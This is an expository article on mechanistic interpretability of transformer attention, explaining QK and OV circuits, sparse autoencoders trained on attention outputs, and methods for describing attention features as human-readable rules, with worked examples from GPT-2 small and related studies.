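# Describing Attention Features in Transformers as Human-Readable Rules

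## Attention heads, sparse features and what a rule would say

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a text and predicts what comes next, and its attention layers carry information from one word to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer such networks, can split the output of an attention layer into thousands of separate signals called features. Each feature is inactive on most text and active in certain contexts. Researchers have mostly worked out what those contexts have in common by reading examples and guessing. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) proposed extracting an explicit rule from the network's own weights, such as "this feature fires on 'then' when 'If' came earlier", and checking how much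 of the feature's behaviour it accounts for.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and from then on keeps one vector per position. Every layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After layer $l$ it is

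$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention layer and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Only the attention term mixes positions. Whatever the vector at the word "bank" holds about a "river" several words earlier, attention put it there.

Much of the work on attention features uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is appealing because it is tiny by present standards, and a patient person can go through its attention heads one by one. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers per position.

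### One head, step by step

In an invented example, one attention head produces a riverbank feature, which is active on the word "bank" when it means the side of a river and inactive when it means a place that lends money. The text is "We rowed up the river and tied the boat to the bank".

At "bank", the head multiplies the current vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position so far, "bank" included, by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key for that position, and by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In this example "bank" is the query position and "river" is one of the key positions. Friedman and colleagues write the whole operation as

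$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i)}{\sum_{k \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_k)}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $a_{t,i}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $i$. (Real models also divide each score by a constant, which makes no difference to the argument.) In GPT-2 small $y_t$ has 64 numbers. A last matrix, $W_O$, maps it back to 768, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. The twelve heads of a layer do this in parallel and independently of one another.

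The softmax denominator matters for writing rules because the total attention is fixed, so a word can weaken a feature simply by drawing attention away from another word. Suppose the scores at "bank" are 3 for "river", 2 for the opening token and 0 for "bank" itself, with all other scores low enough to ignore. Softmax gives "river" 0.71 of the attention and the opening token 0.26. If "savings" also appears earlier in the text, with a score of 4, it takes 0.66 of the attention. "River" still has a score of 3, but its share falls to 0.24.

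The total stays fixed even when no earlier word is relevant, and many heads then put nearly all their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must place almost all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. When Ran-Milo replaced softmax with a version that has no fixed total, the same task needed no sink. He gives a natural example, an "apostrophe head" in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the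 first token.

Some newer designs soften the constraint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head a learned term that takes attention away from the real tokens, though *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found sinks on the first token in these models, mostly in the middle layers. The riverbank head would presumably behave like the apostrophe head. In a text with no river, its attention would rest on the first token, whose value adds little, and the feature would stay off.

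### Where a head attends and what it copies

The four matrices of a head always act in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together determine how much attention each position gets, and Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what a position contributes once it has attention, and they form the OV circuit. To show that the two circuits are separable, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, recording all the attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed at those values on the second. With the attention weights fixed, the attention layers are a purely linear function of the input, which is far easier to analyse.

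The separation limits what a single head can express. The OV circuit treats "river" the same way whichever word attends to it. If the QK circuit also makes "mouth" attend to "river", the riverbank feature will appear on "mouth" too, even if it is wrong there. Elhage and colleagues found such errors in small models. A head that makes "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after "keep" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because it stores one table for where to attend and another for how attending there changes the output, but none for the three words together.

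However, the QK circuit gives only the score before softmax for a pair of words. The final attention weight on "river" also depends on the scores of the other words in the context, so nobody can determine it from a single pair.

### Why heads and neurons are hard to describe

Most attention heads seem to do several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe a whole head with one simple rule, such as "this head links banks to rivers" or "this head closes brackets". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) went through all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by hand, examining the ten features most closely tied to each. They estimate that at least 90% are polysemantic, meaning that they have multiple unrelated roles. This is a judgement by eye, and some roles may look unrelated only because nobody has spotted the connection.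 But *Beyond Components* (2025) provides further evidence that a head can have several roles. It splits a single head, number 6 in layer 9, into independent directions. One separates entities from actions, another responds to how salient an entity is, and a third relates to the start of the sequence.

Conversely, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that simple attention behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, usually spread over several heads. Switching off a whole head is therefore an imprecise test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that the resulting damage shows that the head is important, but not which of its functions was responsible.

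Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, have had the same reputation. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, an article by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that a network may learn more features than it has dimensions and store them as overlapping directions. This helps the network only if each feature is rarely active, because overlapping features interfere when they are active together.

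Two papers from 2026 weaken the case against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) shows that about 200 MLP neurons account for almost all of how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, which is close to the number of learned features needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds that a neuron's strongest activations are about as single-topic as a learned feature's, although neurons do worse when weaker activations are included. Both results concern MLPs. Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons do well because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. A head's output is a weighted sum with no such step, so there is much less reason to expect each of its 64 numbers to be interpretable on its own.

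### Rewriting a vector as a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find the overlapping directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x)\, d_j + \varepsilon, \qquad f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x^\top \tilde d_j + b_j)$$

Each feature $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_j(x)$ is its activation. To compute the activation, the encoder compares $x$ with a detecting direction $\tilde d_j$, adds a constant $b_j$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE does not reproduce. At "bank" in the rowing sentence, the head's output might be 2.1 times the riverbank direction, plus 0.4 times another direction, plus a remainder, with every other activation at exactly zero.

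Training minimises a sum of two terms. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, writing $\hat x$ for the reconstruction,

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j f_j(x)$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the other term penalizes feature activity. Without that penalty, the SAE could use a little of every direction on every input, which would reproduce the vector without helping to explain it. In the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small's attention layers, often fewer than 20 features were active on a given input.

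Rules for attention need two dictionaries of features. Input features come from an SAE trained on the residual stream, which is the head's input. Output features, the ones that need describing, come from an SAE trained on the head's output. Friedman and colleagues took 24,576 input features from an existing SAE and trained a new SAE with 2,048 output features for each head of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary has 32 times as many features as the corresponding vector has dimensions. The riverbank feature is an output feature, while a feature that is active on the token "river", which the head may attend to at an earlier position, is an input feature.

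### Four ways to describe one feature

The SAE gives a value for the riverbank feature at every position in a text, but not the condition that makes the value positive. Nor does its training favour features that a person could understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards an SAE only for reconstruction, and that people have to name the features afterwards.

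The most common description of a feature is a list of examples that activate it, usually the texts on which it is most active. For the riverbank feature, the list might include the rowing sentence, a passage about anglers on the bank of a stream and a sentence about a barge that ran into the bank of a canal. The list is accurate, but many conditions fit it. The feature might require a word for a waterway, a word for a boat or fishing rod, an outdoor setting, or only that the text never mentions money.

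People or language models can also summarise the examples in a free-text label, such as "the word 'bank' in the sense of a riverside". Such a label is easy to read, but it can be hard to tell exactly which cases it covers. For example, it is unclear whether this feature should fire in "They sat on the bank of the Thames", where no general word for a river appears. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) encountered the same difficulty in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". Even their simple label "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include its endpoints.

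A symbolic rule avoids this. "[river] … [bank]" means that the feature fires at "bank" if "river" came earlier, with any text in between, and a computer can check this at every position. The rules of Friedman and colleagues can require that a word appeared earlier, that it did not, or that it appeared often enough. The rules refer to input features, so "[river]" may stand for a group of related tokens. A full description may join many such patterns with "or".

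The remaining candidate is a program. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) looks for Python functions that take a text and return a head's attention weights for every pair of positions. A program for the riverbank head might find each "bank", search backwards for a word for a waterway and give that word most of the weight. This would describe the QK side, but a separate description would still be needed for what the head copies from "river" and therefore which output feature it activates.

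### Precision, coverage and faithfulness

Suppose the riverbank feature is active at 200 positions in a collection of texts, and suppose we know the mechanism in advance, which we never would in practice. In this example, the head attends from "bank" to "river", "stream" or "canal", and a few rarer words have the same effect. Three rules might then compare as follows.

| Rule | Positions where it predicts activity | Of these, active | Precision | Coverage |
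|---|---|---|---|---|
| [canal] … [bank] | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| [river, stream or canal] … [bank] | 210 | 190 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| [water] … [bank] | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Precision is the share of a rule's positive predictions that are right, here 38 out of 40 for the canal rule. Coverage, which most papers call recall, is the share of the feature's activity that the rule accounts for, here 38 out of 200. The canal rule is nearly always right when it applies but leaves about four fifths of the feature's activity unexplained. Papers often report the harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, which is 0.32 for the canal rule and 0.93 for the rule with all three waterways. The three-waterway rule still wrongly predicts activity at 20 positions, perhaps because the head attended to a word like "savings" instead, and it misses the 10 active positions that depend on rarer words.

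Both numbers depend on which texts are in the test, and precision is easier to get wrong. Huang and colleagues show this with a unit that is active only on "2000" and a description that reads "2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the description's precision is 0.50. But a method they examined scored descriptions on ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will include it, so the description will probably get a perfect score. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own evaluation, which compares each feature's strongest activations with random inactive texts. This favours coverage over precision because near misses seldom appear in a random sample.

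The water rule has a different defect, which more text of the same kind would not expose. Texts about rivers tend to mention water, so the rule predicts almost as well as the one that names the waterways, even though the head gives "water" no attention. Deleting "water" from a passage leaves the activation at "bank" unchanged, while deleting "river" reduces it to zero. The rule would be wrong nearly every time on financial reports from bottled-water companies. Šekrst and Geld make the same point about labels. Testing how well a label predicts cannot show whether it captures what a direction does or only names a correlate, which may fail when the data change.

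The water rule is not faithful, because it does not name what the computation depends on. Informally, a faithful explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this definition into conditions that can be checked. The explanation must predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for. Arora and colleagues use "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean the share of a behaviour that remains after disabling everything outside a chosen set of components.

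The two standard interventions inside a model are ablation and steering. Ablating a feature removes its contribution, either by setting its activation to zero or by fixing it at its average over many texts. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Steering adds a feature's direction or changes its strength. For the riverbank feature, one could ablate the input feature for "river" and see whether the activation at "bank" disappears. One could also add the "river" direction at "road" in "We drove up the road to the bank" and see whether the riverbank feature activates.

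Steering can also swap one feature for another. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the experimenters suppressed a feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the Texas feature had been misinterpreted, the predicted change would not have occurred.

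A rule is a claim about what activates a feature, so testing it requires intervening before the feature, on the text or on the input features that the head reads. Ablating the feature itself gives evidence about how the rest of the network uses it. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on certain apostrophes, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to continue words like "let's".

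## What people find when they read the text that activates attention features

In June 2024, Kissane and colleagues described attention features by reading the passages that activate them. They wanted to show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which other researchers had already trained on the residual stream and MLPs, also work on attention outputs, which had been harder to interpret. Most of their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, with some from a two-layer research model called GELU-2L and one layer of Google's Gemma-2B.

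Attention SAEs for much larger models soon followed. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provided SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covered all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) did the same for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It was released in December 2025, according to the *Gemma-3-12B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. The Gemma 3 attention SAEs still follow the 2024 design.

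### One dictionary for twelve heads

For GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues joined the 64-number outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, and trained one SAE per layer to reconstruct that vector. Most of these SAEs have 24,576 features. Friedman and colleagues later trained a separate SAE for each head, but training on all the heads together has the advantage that a single feature can draw on several of them. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, about a paragraph, so the features cannot reflect dependence on a word several pages back.

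The SAE reads the head outputs before the matrix $W_O$ mixes them. The first 64 numbers of every feature direction therefore belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second head, and so on. This gives a simple way to estimate which heads write a feature. If $d_{j,h}$ is the stretch of feature $j$'s direction that belongs to head $h$, the head's share is

$$s_{j,h} = \frac{\lVert d_{j,h} \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert d_{j,k} \rVert}$$

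The shares add up to one. They depend only on the SAE's weights, so you can compute them without running the model.

To find out which earlier word drove a feature in a particular passage, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution (DFA). A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, and the SAE's encoder takes a dot product with that output. Before the ReLU, the activation at position $t$ is therefore also a sum, with one term for each head and each position up to $t$:

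$$f_j^{\text{pre}} = b_j + \sum_{h} \sum_{i \le t} a^{(h)}_{t,i}\; \tilde d_{j,h}^{\top}\, W_V^{(h)} x_i$$

Here $\tilde d_{j,h}$ is the part of the detecting direction that corresponds to head $h$. In the rowing sentence, "bank" gives 0.71 of its attention to "river". Suppose the value of "river" has a dot product of 3 with the detecting direction. Then "river" contributes about 2.1, nearly the whole activation, while the opening token and "bank" together add less than 0.1.

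DFA takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what a head copied but not why the head attended there. Kissane and colleagues say their work does not explain the QK circuit. DFA can also miss words that weaken a feature. When "savings" appears in the rowing passage, it takes attention away from "river" and cuts that word's contribution from 2.1 to about 0.7. But if the value vector of "savings" is unrelated to the feature, the DFA score for "savings" is zero.

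### How many features a reader can make sense of

For each SAE, two of the paper's authors together examined 30 random features, excluding "dead" ones that never activated in 100,000 inputs. They read the 20 passages with the strongest activations and a sample of passages with weaker ones. They could also see the DFA scores, the head shares and the next tokens the feature makes more likely. Their standard was fairly strict. A feature counted as interpretable if, for instance, they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top passages and throughout the weaker sample.

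| Model and layer | Features active per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
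| GPT-2 small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real attention output. If the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.5 when the attention output is set to zero, and is 3.1 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 80%. Kissane and colleagues concede that setting the output to zero may be too harsh a baseline, which would inflate the score.

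On average, the raters could interpret 80% of the features in GPT-2 small. Most differences between layers are too uncertain to draw conclusions from, because 30 features is a small sample. Only layers 8 and 11 have intervals entirely below those of layers 0, 2 and 4, which suggests that features in these later layers are harder to interpret. The Gemma-2B figure is weak evidence about larger models, since it comes from a single layer and an SAE trained with a different method.

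### Repetition, nearby context and topic

Three families of features kept appearing across the models. Induction features respond to repetition. If "A B" came earlier and "A" appears again, they make "B" more likely. Local context features are active for a short stretch of text with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context features stay active through most of a text on some topic.

One local context feature in GELU-2L is active in questions that begin with "Which". Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation. The word "Which" accounts for over half of the variance under DFA, and over 95% when the activation is above 2. The feature makes the model more likely to predict a question mark. A high-level context feature in the same model is active in texts about pets. Its activation comes mostly from one head, which copies from earlier words like "dog"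 and "canine". When the activation is above 2, such words account for over 90% of the variance.

Induction features are surprisingly numerous. Kissane and colleagues found 586 features in GELU-2L that get at least 60% of their weight from head 1.6 (head 6 in layer 1, counting from zero), a known induction head. These make up about 5% of the live features in that SAE. They then tested whether each feature was inactive the first time its pattern occurred and active on repeats. Of the 586, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that get little of their weight from this head. If other families also need a separate feature for every word in the vocabulary, a complete dictionary would have to be very large.

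Other families of attention features in GPT-2 small activate on repeated words, continue a sequence (after "16", they make "17" more likely), predict a name from earlier in the text, or make an earlier word less likely. Another feature predicts "half" in phrases like "three and a half". This surprised the researchers, who would have expected an MLP to compute it because it seems to require both a number and the word "and". They do not consider their list of families complete.

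### A hand-written rule for the "board" feature

Kissane and colleagues looked most closely at an induction feature in GELU-2L. In "blackboard: shared black", the feature is active on the second "black", where repetition suggests that "board" comes next. To check this reading, they wrote a small program that is in effect a rule. It marks the second X in any text of the form [X][board] … [X], where X can be any token but must be the same both times.

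When the researchers compared the program with the feature, they found that strong activations were highly specific to the pattern, while weaker ones included many positions outside it. Some of these positions were loose repetitions that the program was too simple to catch. The researchers also suspect that the dictionary is too small, with about 16,000 features for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and that superposition causes some interference. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test them.

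They also found the opposite error at 68 places in a million tokens, where the program marked the pattern but the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because another word was more likely. One example is code where an opening quotation mark comes before "board" once and before "on" several times. At the next quotation mark, the rule predicts that the feature will be active, but "on" is the better prediction because it has followed the mark more often.

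Kissane and colleagues call these cases false negatives because they treat the pattern as the truth and the feature as its detector. If the pattern is instead used as a rule to describe the feature, the 68 cases are wrong predictions that lower the rule's precision, while activity outside the pattern lowers its coverage. Calculating the precision also requires the total number of predictions, since 68 errors in 100 would give 0.32 and 68 in 2,000 would give 0.97. Whatever the total, the errors seem systematic. A better rule would need an exception for competing continuations, and perhaps a way to count them.

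The researchers then tried to refute their interpretation by testing two alternatives. The first was that the feature responds to any repetition. On a random sequence of tokens repeated several times, it was active only where "board" was the next token. The second was that it is active whenever the model expects "board", for any reason. They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board", and the feature stayed inactive. It became active when they added a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. This edit is better evidence than more examples would be, because it separates the prediction of "board" from an earlier mention of "chalkboard", and the two usually occur together.

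Head 1.6 accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature, and for activations above 5, DFA traces over 99.9% of it to earlier "board" tokens. The rule "active anywhere after 'board'" would still be badly wrong, because X must also match, and that condition sits in the QK circuit, where DFA cannot detect it. Ablating the feature increased the loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the next token.

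### Reading all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the 144 heads do several unrelated jobs, because the ten features with the highest head share all seemed related in only 14 heads. In eight more heads, all but one or two of the ten seemed related. Counting those eight as having a single job lowers the estimate to 85%.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines a job. The top ten features of head 5.10 all seem to track the topic of a text, but some of the topics are unrelated. The annotator counted this as several jobs, although one could reasonably describe it as the single job of tracking the topic. But a head that seems to have one job may have others outside its top ten features, so the researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound.

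Kissane and colleagues confirmed without using SAEs that one head does more than one task. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. The researchers made artificial texts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 did the most damage in both tasks. But some heads do seem to specialise. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 paper about head 10.7, concludes that this head has one main role across the whole training distribution: when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, it makes that word less likely. This accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. Kissane and colleagues found features in layer 10 that do the same thing, and head 10.7 contributed the largest share of their weight.

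Reading can also suggest ideas to test. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both perform induction and had looked redundant, but the top features of 5.1 seemed to require at least two matching tokens before the repeated continuation. Kissane and colleagues took natural passages with matches of this length and replaced one matching token with a random token. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

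Kissane and colleagues made a similar discovery in a well-studied task. After "When John and Mary reached the shop, John handed a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research had shown that heads in layers 5 and 6 pass on some information about the position of the repeated name, but hadn't identified that information. When Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of layer 5 one by one, three stood out. The examples that activated these features suggested that they record whether the repeated name had come before or after "and". To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had other names and extra filler but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When the replacement prompts differed only in having "alongside"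 instead of "and", it kept 43%. With other substitutes for "and", it kept between 29% and 68%.

The same task shows that an SAE that performs well on average can still reconstruct some activations badly. The layer 0 SAE recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text, but using its reconstruction on this task noticeably weakened the model's preference for the right name. The SAEs for layers 7 and 8 had the same problem, so the researchers could not trace the whole computation from feature to feature.

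### What the examples leave out

Features often have less clear meanings at low activations than their strongest examples suggest. The "board", "Which" and pets features all had clear meanings when strongly active and mixed ones when weakly active. Kissane et al. argue that this matters less because strong activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. That is fair if the aim is to understand a feature's main effect, but a rule has to predict the weak cases too. Many newer SAEs avoid part of the problem by setting weak activations to zero. He et al. built theirs this way, but their interpretability ratings cover only residual-stream features and used only the 20 strongest contexts. They warn that the ratings may not reflect behaviour at lower activations.

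The ratings are also subjective. The two raters worked together, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. The raters expect some mistakes, since they may have seen patterns that were not there and missed abstract ones that were.

A more basic problem is that the reader never sees the text where a feature is inactive. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper describes a tool for browsing the examples of whole heads rather than single features, and *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) has since made it available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The examples for one early head clearly show three jobs: it links the two tokens of a year like "1776", links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. The examples containing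 years suggested that the first job covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Examples of strong attention could not have revealed this limit, since they include no years after 1986.

In the middle layers, even the right examples can be hard to understand. Luger and colleagues studied another head that mostly attends between places and people, and they guessed that it detects the odd one out. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of them does not. In 98% of these, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. Yet in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in "a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier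 head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This case would look like noise under a rule that mentions only the visible words, because the head responds to the Zambian features at that position and not to the word "a".

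## Deriving rules from the model's weights

Example passages and direct feature attribution don't explain the QK circuit, but anyone can inspect its weights in an open model. Friedman and colleagues therefore use the weights to express an output feature's activation in terms of the input features at the query position and the key positions, then derive rules from the resulting numbers.

### From one activation to pairs of features

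Take one head and one of its output features, and let $u$ be the direction that the SAE uses to detect this feature. The activation at position $t$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_t^\top u)$, where $y_t$ is the head's attention-weighted sum of values. The input SAE writes the vector at each position as a sum of input features, $x_i = \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, d_k$. Substituting this into the formula for the head gives

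$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} \sum_{k} a_{t,i}\, f_k(x_i)\, V(k)\Big), \qquad V(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The value score $V(k)$ measures how strongly input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a position where $k$ is active.

The attention weight $a_{t,i}$ comes from a score that involves two vectors, one at the query position and one at the key position. Each is a sum of features, so the score is a sum over pairs:

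$$s_{t,i} = \sum_{q} \sum_{k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, A(q,k), \qquad A(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

$A(q,k)$ is the attention score between query feature $q$ and key feature $k$. In the rowing sentence, suppose a "bank" feature has activation 5 at the query position, a "river" feature has activation 6 at the key position, and the attention score between them is 0.1. They contribute 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, the score that gave "river" 0.71 of the attention. If the value score of "river" is 0.5, its value is 6 × 0.5 = 3, and it adds about 0.71 × 3 = 2.1 to the riverbank feature.

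Both $V$ and $A$ depend only on weights, so you can compute them without running the model on any text. $A$ does not involve $u$, so every output feature of a head shares the same table of attention scores. The features differ only in the values $V$ gives the keys.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already expanded attention scores into feature pairs and used this to study a few behaviours of GPT-2 small in detail. Friedman and colleagues wanted an automatic procedure that would describe a feature across all texts.

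The two formulas leave out, among other things, the part of each vector that the SAE fails to reproduce and the layer normalisation that GPT-2 applies before attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights can absorb all of the normalisation except a scale factor that varies with the input. Because that factor is positive, it changes the size of each term but not its sign.

The formulas also omit the constant vector that an SAE's reconstruction usually includes on every input. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) works out the three terms this vector adds to the attention score. Two of them are the same for every key position, so softmax cancels them. The third pairs the constant part of the query with a key feature and makes that key attract attention whatever the current word is, so a rule for such a key needs no query condition.

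### What the signs of the scores mean

If $k$ has a positive value score and a high attention score with $q$, the output feature should be active whenever $q$ is active at the current token and $k$ was active at an earlier one. This is a skip-gram rule, which Friedman and colleagues write as $[k] \ldots [q] \to u$. Their introductory example is "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". Unlike this example, the extracted rules give only the conditions for a feature to fire and don't include a word that it promotes.

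An absence rule comes from a distractor, a key feature $k'$ that has a high attention score with the same $q$ but a low or negative value score. In the running example, the distractor is "Montreal", because a person from Montreal may well speak French.

A distractor with a value score near zero can weaken a feature considerably without making "does not fire" true. If "savings" is added to the rowing sentence and has a value of zero, it only draws attention away from "river", and the feature stays active. If its value is −1.5, it also subtracts about 1.0 from the remaining 0.7, and the feature switches off.

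A counting rule needs attention that spreads over several positions. Suppose $n$ copies of a word each have value 3 and the same score as the opening token, which has value 0. The weighted sum is then $3n/(n+1)$. If the SAE's encoder also subtracts a constant of 1.8, one copy gives 1.5 − 1.8, which ReLU turns into zero, while two copies give 0.2 and three give 0.45. The feature fires only from the second occurrence on. A head can also compare two words. If they have equal scores and opposite values $v$ and $-v$, and occur $n_1$ and $n_2$ times, the sum is proportional to

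$$v\,\frac{n_1 - n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and the feature is active only when the first word is more frequent.

Ge and colleagues found something close to this in layer 1 of GPT-2 small. One feature there is active inside square brackets, and more strongly in deeper nesting. Opening-bracket features from the layer below raise it, closing-bracket features lower it, and most of the positive contribution passes through a single head. In a test string with nested brackets, the opening brackets contributed 103% of the activation inside the inner pair. Just after the inner pair closed, they contributed 314%, presumably because the closing bracket had cancelled most of their effect. The head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a constant term, so the rule would be roughly "more brackets have opened than closed", with no condition on the current token.

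### Skip-trigrams and the objection to them

The idea of reading such patterns from weights goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who studied small models with attention layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, the heads read only token embeddings and positions. Multiplying the QK and OV circuits by the embeddings therefore gives one table of which tokens attend to which and another of how attending to a token changes the prediction. Elhage and colleagues combined these tables into skip-trigrams of the form "A … B C", meaning that if A came earlier and the current token is B, C becomes more or less likely.

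One of the largest entries makes "nes" more likely when the token "K" appears after "Israel", whose parliament is the Knesset. Many entries described copying. For example, the name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and then predict "alph". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying, as measured by a summary statistic based on eigenvalues.

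However, a table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the procedure is clear but there is too much content for anyone to keep in mind.

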